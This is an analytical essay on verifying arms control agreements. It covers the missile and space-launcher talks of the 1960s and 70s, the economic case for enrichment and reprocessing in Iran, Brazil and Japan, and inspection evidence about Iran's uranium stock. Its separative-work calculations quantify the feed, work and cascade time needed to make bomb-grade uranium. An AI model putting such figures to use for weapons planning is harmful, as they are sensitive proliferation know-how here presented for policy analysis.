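### Detecting cheating without disclosing secrets

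When outsiders can't tell military from civilian use of a technology at a distance, they can ask to inspect it up close. How much an inspection burdens the owner depends on what Vaynman and Volpe call integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They assess integration by the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), since cheap technologies spread.

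Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more than the item under inspection. Foreign inspectors who visit a drone factory to check that it is not making armed drones may discover weaknesses that other military drones share, and trade secrets worth passing to competitors at home. They also learn which civilian factories an enemy would need to bomb in wartime. Inspections under an arms control agreement therefore have to reveal enough to detect cheating without leaving a member open to attack, and for some technologies this may be impossible.

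Nuclear technology is easier in this respect because it has few uses and operators mostly keep it apart from everything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage on nuclear technology, but they did not raise wider military risks. Vaynman and Volpe think this isolation helps explain why so many states accept intrusive inspections of their nuclear plants.

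Combining the two qualities gives four predictions. Vaynman and Volpe tested them on 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Five technologies count twice because they changed category over time, for a total of 29 episodes.

| Technology | Prediction | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, few uses | Best prospects; most kinds of monitoring will do | 2 | 2 |
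| Distinguishable, widely used | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | 16 | 16 |
| Indistinguishable, few uses | Modest prospects; states need intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 6 | 3 |
| Indistinguishable, widely used | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail | 5 | 1 |

Vaynman and Volpe place only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They expect artificial intelligence to fall there too. They scored 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

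### Missiles and space launchers

Long-range rockets changed category after the early years of space flight, when a satellite launcher was a ballistic missile with a different payload. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a modified R-7 missile, and American astronauts first reached orbit on modified Atlas missiles. American intelligence analysts reported in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites.

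A later American estimate, in The Black Vault's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1973), explained that the Soviets had used missile boosters in their space programme because they were already available, kept costs down and were likely to work. A purely civilian space agency with access to those boosters would have been tempted to do the same, so the shared hardware had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and did not show that the space programme was a cover for something else.

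In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and characteristics of their strategic nuclear missiles and bombers. Space launchers would stay unlimited, so a country could cheat by stockpiling "space" boosters and later putting warheads on them. To address this, the American plan applied a consistency test to every rocket. Each side would declare its booster factories and production plans, state the purpose of each space booster, announce every launch and let observers examine the vehicle beforehand. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks ended without an agreement.

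Vaynman and Volpe attribute the failure largely to the difficulty of telling the two kinds of rocket apart, which made the intrusive inspections necessary. A declassified history of the American arms control agency, published by the LBJ Library (2025), offers some support for this. It records that Soviet officials considered the inspections excessive, and that their negotiator hinted in private that something might be possible without them.

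The same history describes other obstacles. Soviet officials objected that the freeze would still permit a planned NATO nuclear force, and the agency's historians concluded that Moscow would not accept any measure that preserved American nuclear superiority. The timing also suggests that inspection was not the only obstacle. A British minister told Parliament in July 1964 that the Russians would not accept the freeze, according to Hansard (1964), before the United States presented its detailed verification plan in August.

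Soviet officials also objected to inspection when it didn't involve telling civilian rockets from military ones. In March 1964, after an American official raised the inspection of closed nuclear plants, the Soviet ambassador cited a traditional policy of "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Vaynman and Volpe found signs that the United States would not have carried out its own proposal. American officials privately feared that inspectors at factories making re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would learn American warhead secrets. That fear fits poorly with the theory, which treats rockets in this period as a technology with few uses that should be fairly safe to inspect. Inspectors who learn a weapon's secrets can do serious damage even if they learn nothing about other forces.

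By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket looked different because they had different jobs. A missile has to survive an attack and launch at short notice in any weather, so both countries put missiles in hardened underground silos and later on mobile launchers. They also tended to use solid fuel, which can be stored inside the rocket. A space launcher has to lift heavy payloads but can wait for a clear day, so space agencies kept using liquid fuel and large launch pads at well-known sites. American analysts could easily tell the programmes apart in a 1971 estimate. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 and again in 1979, with each side checking the other by satellite and other intelligence.

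The change may not be permanent. Iran tested a solid-fuel satellite launcher in 2022, and Iran and China have launched satellites from mobile launchers. Vaynman and Volpe say that observers can still tell such launches from missile tests and that turning a launcher into a missile would take considerable work. But the owner partly controls how easy the two are to tell apart. A country with a purely civilian space programme can make this plain by using liquid fuel and a fixed launch pad. If a country could do so cheaply and doesn't, outsiders have some reason to wonder why.

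### How far the evidence goes

Between the failure of 1964 and the success of 1972, the Soviet Union also caught up in missile numbers, reconnaissance satellites improved, and NATO dropped its plan for a joint nuclear force. Each of these changes could also explain why failure was followed by success, so the two outcomes cannot show which mattered most. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the analysts of 1971 wrote about differences between the rockets and did not credit better cameras. This shows that distinguishability had increased, but not that the increase made agreement possible.

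The wider data set has similar problems. Vaynman and Volpe had to reduce several attributes to a grade of "high" or "low", and their code book leaves the weight of each attribute to judgement. They also judged whether each episode supported their own theory, knowing how every negotiation had ended. The dates when technologies change category are judgements too. Vaynman and Volpe date the shift in rockets to 1970, although the United States was already moving its missiles into silos in the mid-1960s.

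Some of Vaynman and Volpe's scoring looks generous. They count both the failure to limit early rockets and the success in limiting nuclear technology as strong support for the same prediction, because "modest prospects" allows for either. Each outcome therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely supports the theory. They can reply that they also predict what negotiators will argue about, which is a fair defence where the archives are good. It is weaker for motor vehicles, which they count as strong support for the dead zone although they list no attempt to limit them. They score early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral because states had other reasons not to want limits, and the same is surely true of motor vehicles. On the other hand, they left out components and general technologies such as semiconductors, most of which would have fallen in the dead zone and easily confirmed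 the prediction.

States reached agreements in all 18 episodes with distinguishable technologies but in only 4 of the 11 with indistinguishable ones. This is a strong pattern, but the 18 episodes are not independent. A single treaty, the 1990 agreement on conventional forces in Europe, limited what the data set counts as four technologies: armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. In three other episodes, the victors of a war imposed the limits on the losers.

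The evidence that integration decides whether states reach an agreement is much weaker. Among distinguishable technologies, integration made no difference to whether states reached one, though it may have affected how they monitored compliance. Among indistinguishable technologies, states reached agreements in three of six episodes for those with few uses and in one of five for those widely used. If the four agreements were distributed at random among those eleven episodes, at least three would be in the group of six about 35% of the time.

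A better test compares two weapons negotiations that the same governments held at the same time. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their second agreement on missiles while their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. The two negotiations involved different technologies but took place under the same political relations and balance of power. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American space shuttle to count as a weapon, and the Americans, who regarded it as civilian, struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless.

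In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections could disclose too much. These arguments match the theory almost exactly, but a government that simply wanted anti-satellite weapons would have said the same. Records from the Carter administration are more persuasive. In 1977 its officials told one another that verification would be extremely difficult, when they were preparing to seek a ban and needed no excuse to avoid one.

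## Economic studies: would a purely civilian planner pay for it?

Economists test a stated purpose by imagining a planner who has no other. They first state the civilian goal without naming the disputed technology, for example as "reliable electricity" rather than "reactor fuel made at home", which assumes the technology is needed. Next they price the cheapest way to reach the goal, including any insurance a prudent buyer would want. Then they price the programme as its owner built it, over the same years and at the same interest rate. If the programme costs much more than the alternative, a wish for weapons is only one possible explanation.

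### Wohlstetter on plutonium fuel

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied this kind of reasoning in his 1976 article *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, reprinted in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski, 2010). Governments and companies then expected reprocessing to become a normal part of nuclear power. Operators would burn the separated plutonium in ordinary reactors, and later in breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Wohlstetter saw that a country could follow this plan, under inspection and without breaking any rule, until it had enough separated plutonium for many bombs. It would not have to decide beforehand whether it wanted one. Because its electricity customers would already have paid for the reprocessing plant, the plutonium would be nearly free.

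Wohlstetter wanted to separate safe from dangerous activities by warning time. He estimated that a laboratory costing about $1.4 million could turn stored plutonium compounds into metal within a week, which would leave other governments almost no time to act on an inspector's alarm. He used the economics to show how little anyone would lose by giving up plutonium fuel. Its supporters said it would save money and uranium, make waste easier to handle and supply the first breeders. Wohlstetter replied that estimates of the cost had risen tenfold in ten years, and that even free reprocessing would change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2%. The owners of one American plant, at Barnwell, had expected to pay about $50 million but had already spent $250 million, and the total might reach a billion.

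He blamed the supposed uranium shortage largely on bad forecasts. In 1970 American officials expected the country to have 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985. By 1976 they expected 145 at most, which would require far less uranium.

Wohlstetter argues that outsiders can object to an activity that brings almost no benefit and a good deal of danger, even when its owner is sincere about its civilian purpose. Because this argument doesn't depend on knowing the owner's intentions, it is better than the cruder idea people sometimes take from him, that an uneconomic plant must be a weapons plant. His own figures count against that idea. General Electric had lost at least $500 million on 13 reactor contracts, and other manufacturers were losing money too. When most of a civilian industry runs at a loss, a loss is very weak evidence of a weapons purpose, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

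Sokolski later applied the argument to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reading Article IV as protecting only activities that bring a measurable benefit and are far enough from bomb-making for inspectors to give timely warning. His precedent is the treaty's promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. No country ever applied for them, because cleaning up the radioactive debris would have made them more expensive than ordinary explosives. But governments gave up very little when they dropped nuclear excavation, and those that own enrichment plants would have more to lose. Sokolski concedes that most foreign ministries think Article IV also covers activities that lose money.

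### The case for reactors in Iran

Iran's government says that nuclear power will free oil and gas for export and prepare the country for when they run out. Reactors running on imported fuel could do both. In *The Iranian Petroleum Crisis and United States National Security* (2007), Roger Stern argued that Iran's oil exports were heading for a steep decline because the state invested too little in its fields while subsidies drove up consumption at home. A government that depended on oil revenue might therefore have a real need for nuclear power. Stern thought exports could reach zero by about 2015, which did not happen, but Iran does have an energy problem. Kasraie (2026), in *The immense cost of Iran's nuclear program*, puts the shortfall in its electricity supply at 25,000 megawatts.

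Even if Stern is right about the shortage, reactors may not be the cheapest remedy. In *The Economics of Energy Independence for Iran*, Wood, Milazzo and colleagues (2007) accepted long-term energy independence as a worthwhile goal but concluded that the nuclear programme would not achieve it and might delay it, by taking money from projects that would ease the country's current energy problems. Physicist Frank von Hippel made a similar point in *National Fuel Stockpiles* (Arms Control Today, 2008), noting that Iran had huge reserves of natural gas, that gas-fired power stations cost much less to build than reactors, and that in 2003 the country was still burning off gas that came up with its oil.

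After the 1979 revolution, an Iranian analysis found that a gas-fired station would cost $300 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $2,500 to $3,000 for the unfinished Bushehr reactors, according to *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (Vaez and Sadjadpour, 2013). The new government halted construction for both economic and political reasons.

Bushehr entered commercial service in 2013. The energy analyst Umud Shokri, quoted by Kasraie, estimates that it cost $8–11 billion in total. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, that is $8,000 to $11,000 per kilowatt, compared with about $4,000 for a typical new reactor in 2008. The plant supplied about 2% of Iran's electricity in 2013, by Vaez and Sadjadpour's figures, while old and badly maintained transmission lines lost 15%. Halving those losses would have saved more than three times as much electricity as Bushehr supplied.

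Much of the money for Bushehr had already been spent when later governments decided to finish it. One of its two reactors was 85% complete in 1979, although Iraqi air raids later badly damaged the site. A planner who inherits a half-built plant should compare only the remaining cost with the alternatives. Kasraie cites estimates of about $5 billion to complete it, which is expensive compared with gas but not implausible for a reactor. On these figures, Bushehr looks like the kind of bad investment that many governments make. It also runs on Russian fuel, so Iran doesn't need centrifuges to supply it.

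### The case for enrichment

Enrichment is much harder to defend on economic grounds. LaMontagne's 2005 Harvard report for the American nuclear security agency, *Multinational Approaches To Limiting The Spread Of Sensitive Nuclear Fuel Cycle Capabilities*, compared the cost to a country of building its own plant with that of buying enrichment abroad. A commercial plant would cost at least $1 billion, or $58 million a year when spread over 40 years at 5% interest. Running costs would bring the total to well over $100 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 125,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, which cost $13.7 million at the 2005 price of $110 each. LaMontagne concluded that a country would need about ten such reactors before its own plant made economic sense.

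This comparison is lopsided because a country with one reactor wouldn't build a plant as large as the commercial ones LaMontagne used as a guide to cost. Each of those would produce at least 3 million SWU a year, enough for 24 reactors. He recognised that a plant producing a few hundred thousand SWU a year would be enough, but dismissed that option mainly because officials at USEC told him it would be uneconomic. USEC was an American company that sold enrichment, so it had an interest in discouraging customers from enriching their own uranium.

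The numbers for a small plant are better for Brazil, which has published its spending. Arms Control Today reports that Brazil expected to spend about $304 million to build capacity for 203,000 SWU a year, enough to fuel about 1,500 megawatts of reactors. Belkis Cabrera-Palmer and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that each SWU would cost $147 to produce.

A break-even calculation shows where a figure like that comes from. If K is the cost of building the plant, r the interest rate and t the plant's life in years, the yearly payment that recovers the investment is

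K × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Spread over 30 years at 5%, the capital cost K of $304 million comes to $19.8 million a year, or $97 for each of the 203,000 SWU produced annually. The $147 estimate leaves about $50 per SWU for staff, power and maintenance. At a market price of $147, the plant breaks even. It would have roughly done so in 2008, when the price was about $150, but would have lost money at the prices of $110 in 2005 and about $85 in 1998.

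The result also depends on how long the centrifuges last. Nearly all the machines in Japan's national enrichment plant failed early. If Brazil's lasted only ten years, the same formula would give $39.4 million a year, and the cost of each SWU would rise to about $244. (This treats the whole investment as centrifuges, which somewhat overstates the damage.)

| Market price per SWU | Yearly result if centrifuges last 30 years | Yearly result if they last 10 years |
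|---|---|---|
| $150 | $1 million profit | $19 million loss |
| $110 | $8 million loss | $27 million loss |
| $85 | $13 million loss | $32 million loss |

These are small sums for a government. Reactors with a combined capacity of 1,500 megawatts produce nearly 12 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even the worst loss in the table adds less than 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 3% of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant. A small enrichment plant usually fails the test, but not by enough to prove that its owner has a secret reason to want it.

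Iran's plants would probably do worse than Brazil's. Iran had to protect them against bombing, and it bought its first centrifuge designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In 2008 only Russia and Urenco, a European company, had advanced centrifuges of proven reliability. Although France and China had nuclear weapons and large nuclear industries, both chose those suppliers' machines for new plants. Iran also had fewer reactors to spread the cost over. Bushehr needs about 140,000 SWU a year by von Hippel's figures. If a plant the size of Brazil's supplied only Bushehr and its yearly costs stayed the same, each SWU would cost about $213. Russia supplies Bushehr's fuel and has agreed to supply the further reactors it is building there, according to the Arms Control Association.

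Iran's shortage of uranium weakens the argument that it needs enrichment for energy independence. Arms Control Today puts Iran's known resources at about 2,000 tons, which would supply one large reactor for ten years. Geologists' more speculative estimates add 16,000 tons, but the 20,000 megawatts of reactors that Iran planned would use that up in four or five years. Iran would have to import natural uranium to run those reactors, so its centrifuges would only replace dependence on foreign enriched uranium with dependence on foreign natural uranium.

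Iranian planners can answer that a small plant is a step towards a larger one, which would be cheaper to run once Iran had more reactors. That argument is reasonable if those reactors will be built. In 2008 Iran planned to have 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity within 20 years. In 2026 it had the same target for 2041, and its only operating nuclear power station was still Bushehr, with a single 1,000-megawatt unit.

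Higher market prices could also improve the case for small plants, since a plant that loses money at $110 per SWU could make money at $180. LaMontagne expected planned plants to meet demand far into the future. But by 2026 the United States had banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers due to end late in 2027, and the Government Accountability Office warned in *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) that supply might fall short once the waivers end.

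### Paying for security of supply

The figures so far leave out the risk that a foreign supplier stops deliveries. Iran's usual example is the Shah's $1 billion investment in Eurodif. The investment was a loan that gave Iran a right to 10% of the French plant's output, and his government added $180 million to it in 1977. After the revolution, France refused to deliver any of that output. In 1991, after a long legal fight, Iran recovered $1.6 billion for the original loan and interest, but the settlement gave it no right to fuel. Iran was still an indirect shareholder in Eurodif when Vaez and Sadjadpour wrote in 2013.

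Iran therefore got its money back but not its uranium, which supports the argument that a contract does not guarantee fuel. Iran lost no electricity in the dispute, though, because the revolutionary government had abandoned the country's power reactors in 1979. The Tehran research reactor is a better example, because it had to shut down for a time after the United States stopped supplying its fuel during the hostage crisis. However, the Arms Control Association notes that renewed American and European sanctions have not prevented Iran from buying fuel for the reactors it operates.

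Von Hippel estimated that a large reactor standing idle for lack of fuel would cost its owner at least $200 million a year in lost return on the investment. Brazil's plant could supply one and a half such reactors, so a complete cut-off would cost about $300 million a year. At a market price of $110, the plant loses about $8 million a year. It is therefore worth having as insurance if the annual chance of a year-long cut-off is above roughly 2.5%. A government that has quarrelled with most of the world's fuel suppliers could honestly believe the chance is that high.

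Cheaper or safer insurance may exist, however. Arms Control Today reports that Swiss electricity companies kept three to five years of fresh fuel in store when they distrusted the market. A five-year stock for a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs about $300 million, and the interest on that is $15 million a year, about 2% of the cost of the electricity. For 1,500 megawatts, the interest is $22 million a year. A stockpile could therefore cost somewhat more than a small enrichment plant whose centrifuges last, and about the same as one whose centrifuges don't. It also avoids a problem with international fuel banks, which would release fuel only to countries that the IAEA had certified as meeting their obligations. Iran could expect its certification to be held up by the sort of dispute it was already having.

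Suppose the stockpile costs $15 million a year more than the plant. Under the rule that a capability should beat its best substitute, the plant is the better choice only if the expected cost of its extra danger is below $15 million a year. Von Hippel feared that Iran's enrichment could provoke a trillion-dollar war. If the plant added a 1 in 50,000 chance of such a war each year, the expected cost would be $20 million a year, and the stockpile would be the better choice. The case for enrichment is far weaker on this comparison than on whether it loses money.

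Iran could fairly complain that outsiders made the safer option, a fuel stockpile, hard to get. The official offer of 2006 included a fuel reserve, but American policy in 2008 seemed aimed at preventing Iran from building up a stock of enriched uranium in any form. Russia reportedly agreed, at Washington's request, to a contract that supplied Bushehr with fuel only as the reactor needed it. Washington objected to a stockpile because fresh fuel already contains enriched uranium, and feeding that into centrifuges instead of natural uranium could more than triple the rate at which they produced bomb material. But this danger exists mainly because Iran has centrifuges, and the objection would have been much weaker if Iran had agreed to give them up.

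### Counting sanctions and war

Some studies estimate the programme's total cost to the country. Vaez and Sadjadpour estimate that it has cost Iran well over $100 billion in lost oil revenue and foreign investment. Kasraie puts the losses from sanctions at $2–3 trillion, but attributes this only to "some estimates", which is too weak a source for such a large number. Either total is far larger than the value of the fuel. Most of the cost is due to the centrifuges, since the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment but did not ask it to close Bushehr.

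An Iranian planner would want to know these totals, but they are less useful to an outsider judging the programme's purpose. Other governments imposed sanctions partly because they suspected the programme was military, so it is circular to treat the cost of those sanctions as evidence of a military purpose. An opponent could make any capability look irrational by threatening to punish its owner. Counting the damage from the American and Israeli bombing of 2025 and 2026 raises the same problem.

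Iran's persistence is better evidence of its motives than the programme's total cost. A government that keeps paying, year after year, for something worth a few million dollars in fuel must value it for another reason. It could want a weapons option, or it could be resisting foreign pressure to defend its authority at home. Vaez and Sadjadpour think the programme had become entangled with "too much pride" and sunk costs for Iran simply to abandon it.

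### Why civilian programmes lose money

Japan has paid for uneconomic nuclear technology for decades without building a bomb. In 1998 its enrichment plant reportedly produced each SWU for $150 when the world price was about $85. At its full capacity of 1.05 million SWU a year, the plant would lose about $68 million annually, several times what Brazil's plant would lose in most of the cases above.

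Japan's reprocessing policy has lasted even longer. AP (2026) reports that the government defends it as a way to get more energy from imported fuel and to reduce the volume and toxicity of waste. The reactor Japan designed to reuse plutonium failed, and by 2026 the recycling plan had stalled. LaMontagne judged in 2005 that reprocessing would pay only if uranium and enrichment prices rose dramatically.

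Japan has promised internationally not to hold plutonium that has no planned use, according to NHK's *プルトニウム 日本の保有 46.1トン 前年比 0.6トン増 原子力委* (2021). It held about 10 tons of separated plutonium in 1993 and 47 tons at the end of 2016, most of it in Britain and France. At the end of 2025 it held about 44.4 tons, 9.9 of them in Japan, according to 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*, which quotes a Chinese arms control official citing a Japanese government report. AP says that the stockpile could arm thousands of bombs. The promise has not kept the stock small, because a government can plan to use plutonium for decades without doing so.

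In 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission tightened the policy so that regulators would allow only as much reprocessing as ordinary reactors needed for fuel made with plutonium (Nippon.com, *プルトニウム保有量の削減へ方針転換*, 2018). The commission set no target or date for reducing the stock. Only four reactors were using such fuel at the time, and electricity companies hoped for 16 to 18. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, would separate about 7 tons of plutonium a year at full output. Unless reactors burned it, one year's production would more than cancel the 2.6-ton reduction Japan achieved between 2016 and 2025.

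Waste probably explains much of this. By December 2025, storage pools at 17 Japanese nuclear plants held more than 17,000 tons of used fuel and were nearly 80% full. As long as the official plan is to recycle that fuel, it counts as a future resource. If Japan dropped the plan, it would have to treat the fuel as waste, which it has nowhere to bury. Japanese electricity companies therefore have a strong reason to support reprocessing even if the plutonium is worthless.

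Japan still isn't a clear case of wasteful spending with no military motive. The same Chinese official accuses Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet of trying to build up the country's nuclear potential. China is a rival with its own reasons to make that accusation, but a stock this large gives Japan a latent capability whatever its government intends. Some officials could value that capability while others worry only about storage pools. Japan's decades without a bomb are good evidence that it has no active weapons programme, but much weaker evidence that it isn't hedging.

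Bureaucratic interest and prestige also mattered under the Shah, who saw nuclear technology as a symbol of modern power. Vaez and Sadjadpour report that his atomic energy organisation's yearly budget rose from $31 million in 1975 to more than $3 billion in 1977, and that its staff were among the best paid in Iran. Enthusiasm for an oversized programme was not only Iranian, since an American research institute had advised that Iran would need 23,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1994. Wohlstetter noticed a similar pressure elsewhere, as two decades of government promotion had created many nuclear engineers and officials whose careers depended on more nuclear power.

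A missing economic study can have an innocent explanation. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded $900 million to each of three companies to expand enrichment for civilian reactors. Two of the awards are for uranium enriched above the usual level for use in new types of reactor. GAO found that the department had not documented any analysis of how the $2.7 billion would affect commercial production, and so could not show that it was spending the right amount. Officials replied that there was nothing to analyse because the market for the new fuel did not exist yet, and that they had consulted industry and existing studies.

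GAO did not call the awards uneconomic, and the United States has large civilian demand that a domestic plant could serve. It already has nuclear weapons and plans separately for its military uranium, so a secret bomb programme is a very poor explanation for the missing analysis. The awards are meant to reduce dependence on foreign enrichment, which is also one of Iran's stated aims. Under the "economic rationale" clause in the leaked 2006 draft, being unable to produce an economic analysis would have counted against Iran.

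### Reading a failed test

When a programme fails the economic test by a wide margin, outsiders can reject the claim that cheap energy is its only purpose. The size of the loss doesn't help them much in deciding whether the motive is insurance, prestige, a troublesome waste problem, bargaining power, hedging or a bomb. They can learn more by offering the owner a substitute that meets the stated need. If the real concern is security of supply, a fuel stockpile under the owner's control should be attractive. LaMontagne thought guaranteed supplies could expose other motives in this way, though the offer has to be credible, and a government may refuse a good one because it distrusts the people making it.

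Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, has said that enrichment is not merely an economic issue. The Arms Control Association says Iran's leaders want the same treatment as other treaty members and see enrichment as leverage in case the United States abandons another agreement. Once a government admits to reasons beyond economics, another study showing that imported fuel is cheaper adds little. Outsiders then have to decide whether independence or bargaining power is worth the danger.

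Passing the economic test doesn't show that a plant is safe either. Economies of scale favour large plants, and large plants can make more bomb material. Producing 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,000 SWU. Brazil's small plant, which struggles to break even, could in principle do that much enrichment about 40 times a year. A plant serving ten reactors, the number LaMontagne thought would justify building one, could do it about 250 times a year.

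## Technical comparisons and inspections: does the capability fit the declared use?

Engineers can apply the consistency test without knowing any prices. They check whether a plant's location, kind of product, output and timing fit the declared use. For uranium, they check the product's chemical form as well as its enrichment level, because centrifuges take uranium as a gas, most power reactors use it as an oxide, and a bomb needs it as metal.

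The kind of capability a state builds doesn't always show what it is for. At Isfahan, Iran built a line for turning uranium into metal and told the IAEA that the line would make reactor fuel. As the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out, the same line could have made warhead parts. Iran had never operated it when Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

Location can be just as ambiguous. Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2026 that Iran builds underground to protect its facilities from attack, not to hide anything (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Two bombing campaigns make that believable, since even a government that wanted only reactor fuel would build underground after them.

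Telling inspectors late about a new plant raises suspicion. An IAEA rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build. In 2021, Iran went back to an older version, which lets it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA says that no other state with a full safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities does this. But a state that expects air raids has an innocent reason to keep a plant's location secret, so late notice is weaker evidence against Iran than it would be against Brazil.

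### How much enrichment a reactor and a bomb need

Amount is easier to judge because physics fixes most of it. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* measures an enrichment task by the uranium it uses up, the separative work, the number of centrifuges and the electricity. Separative work is the best of these for comparing a plant with its purpose, because it does not depend on the design of the machines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, the physicist Paul Dirac worked out the idea in 1941. He gave every mixture of light and heavy atoms a "value", and counted the work of separation as the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

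SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P is the weight of the enriched product in kilograms, T the weight of the waste (engineers call it tails) and F the weight of the uranium fed in. The small letters p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The value function is

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Since no uranium disappears, the weights follow from the product the operator wants:

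F = P × (p − t) / (f − t) and T = F − P

A reactor the size of Bushehr uses about 20 tonnes of 4.5% fuel a year. With natural uranium at 0.711% and tails at 0.3%, the operator needs 204,380 kg of feed and is left with 184,380 kg of tails. With V(0.045) = 2.780, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, the formula gives about 125,000 SWU. That agrees with LaMontagne's figure for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Citizendium's *Separative Work Units (SWUs)* gives about 120,000 for a 1,300-megawatt station that burns slightly less enriched fuel.

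This example assumes a bomb that uses 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing that uranium requires 5,456 kg of feed and leaves 5,431 kg of tails. The value function V(0.9) is 1.758, and the enrichment takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU) in total.

A plant just large enough to fuel one power reactor could make material for about 26 bombs a year. A plant one twenty-sixth that size would take 26 years to make one year's reactor fuel, but could make enough material for a bomb in one year. If both owners say they want to fuel a power reactor, only the large plant passes the consistency test, although it could make 26 times as much bomb material. The owner of the small plant could even pass by enlarging it, so fitting the declared use is not enough to justify a plant.

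For small reactors, the two are more compatible. The Tehran research reactor uses 5–7 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026). By the same formula, producing that fuel takes 190–270 SWU a year. A plant with exactly that capacity, starting from natural uranium, would need about 18 years or more to make enough material for one bomb.

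Stocks change these numbers a great deal, as the same formula shows for 25 kg at 90%:

| Starting material | Share of uranium-235 left in tails | Feed needed | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,456 kg | 4,800 SWU |
| 5% | 1% | 556 kg | 960 SWU |
| 20% | 5% | 142 kg | 235 SWU |
| 60% | 20% | 44 kg | 56 SWU |

(To save work, an operator in a hurry leaves more uranium-235 in the tails when the feed is already enriched.) The last row matters most for Iran. If each of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges delivers about 5 SWU a year, a single cascade of 170 could enrich enough uranium for one bomb from 60% to 90% in under four weeks.

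### Iran's reactors and its stock

Iran's two main users of enriched uranium, Bushehr and the Tehran reactor, relied on Russian fuel in 2025, but Iran had also built up a large stock of its own. The table gives the IAEA's estimate of the enriched uranium Iran held as gas on 13 June 2025. It also shows the enrichment work needed to produce each batch, assuming it was at the top of its enrichment band.

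| Enrichment | Weight | Work it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391 kg | 4,000 SWU |
| Up to 5% | 6,024 kg | 43,000 SWU |
| Up to 20% | 184 kg | 7,000 SWU |
| Up to 60% | 441 kg | 55,000 SWU |

Enriching the whole stock took about 110,000 SWU, less than Bushehr uses in a year. That made it a small fuel reserve for a power station, and half of that work went into the 60% material, which no Iranian reactor burns. An operator building up power-reactor fuel would have stopped at 5% and had roughly twice as much of it.

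A surplus can be weak evidence, however. In March 2026 Steve Witkoff, who had led the American side in talks with Iran, told reporters that Iran was using the Tehran reactor as a cover for stockpiling, citing its seven or eight years' supply of fuel. The Arms Control Association replied that the IAEA had recorded this fuel all along, that it came to only 45.5 kg, and that Iran had had trouble buying fuel in the past. The uranium was already in finished fuel assemblies, so Iran would have had to turn it back into gas before enriching it further. By the table above, 45.5 kg of 20% uranium is about a third of what one bomb requires.

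Witkoff pointed to a real mismatch, since even the cautious Swiss power companies stocked no more than five years' fuel. But he didn't ask how likely a large stockpile would be if the stated civilian purpose were true. An owner who once had to shut down a reactor for lack of fuel would probably keep more than usual.

Witkoff made a similar mistake about an offer of free fuel for Iran's research reactors. He said Iran rejected it as an assault on its dignity, and he took the refusal as proof that the stated medical purpose was a pretext. But Iran had little reason to believe the offer. The United States had left the 2015 agreement and then joined an attack during negotiations, and Witkoff gave no sign that he had worked out how to guarantee delivery.

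### Explanations for the 60% uranium

The medical isotope explanation is the most specific, so outsiders can check it. Politics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, quotes an interview in which Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the uranium enriched to 60% was not for fuel. He said technicians would make it into small targets, put them in the Tehran reactor and extract molybdenum. Hospitals use a decay product of one molybdenum isotope in scans, and producers elsewhere have made that isotope from highly enriched uranium targets. This kind of material therefore fits the declared use, although uranium enriched to below 20% would also work.

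The amount of 60% uranium Iran produced does not fit the declared use at all. Crisis Group, citing media accounts of an IAEA report, records that in March 2022 Iran converted 2.1 kg of it for targets and made 88, containing about 516 grams. At 2.1 kg a year, the stock of June 2025 would have lasted two centuries. Iran produced 185 kg in the last full quarter before the bombing. Growth in demand or a long interruption in supply might justify some extra material, but nowhere near these quantities.

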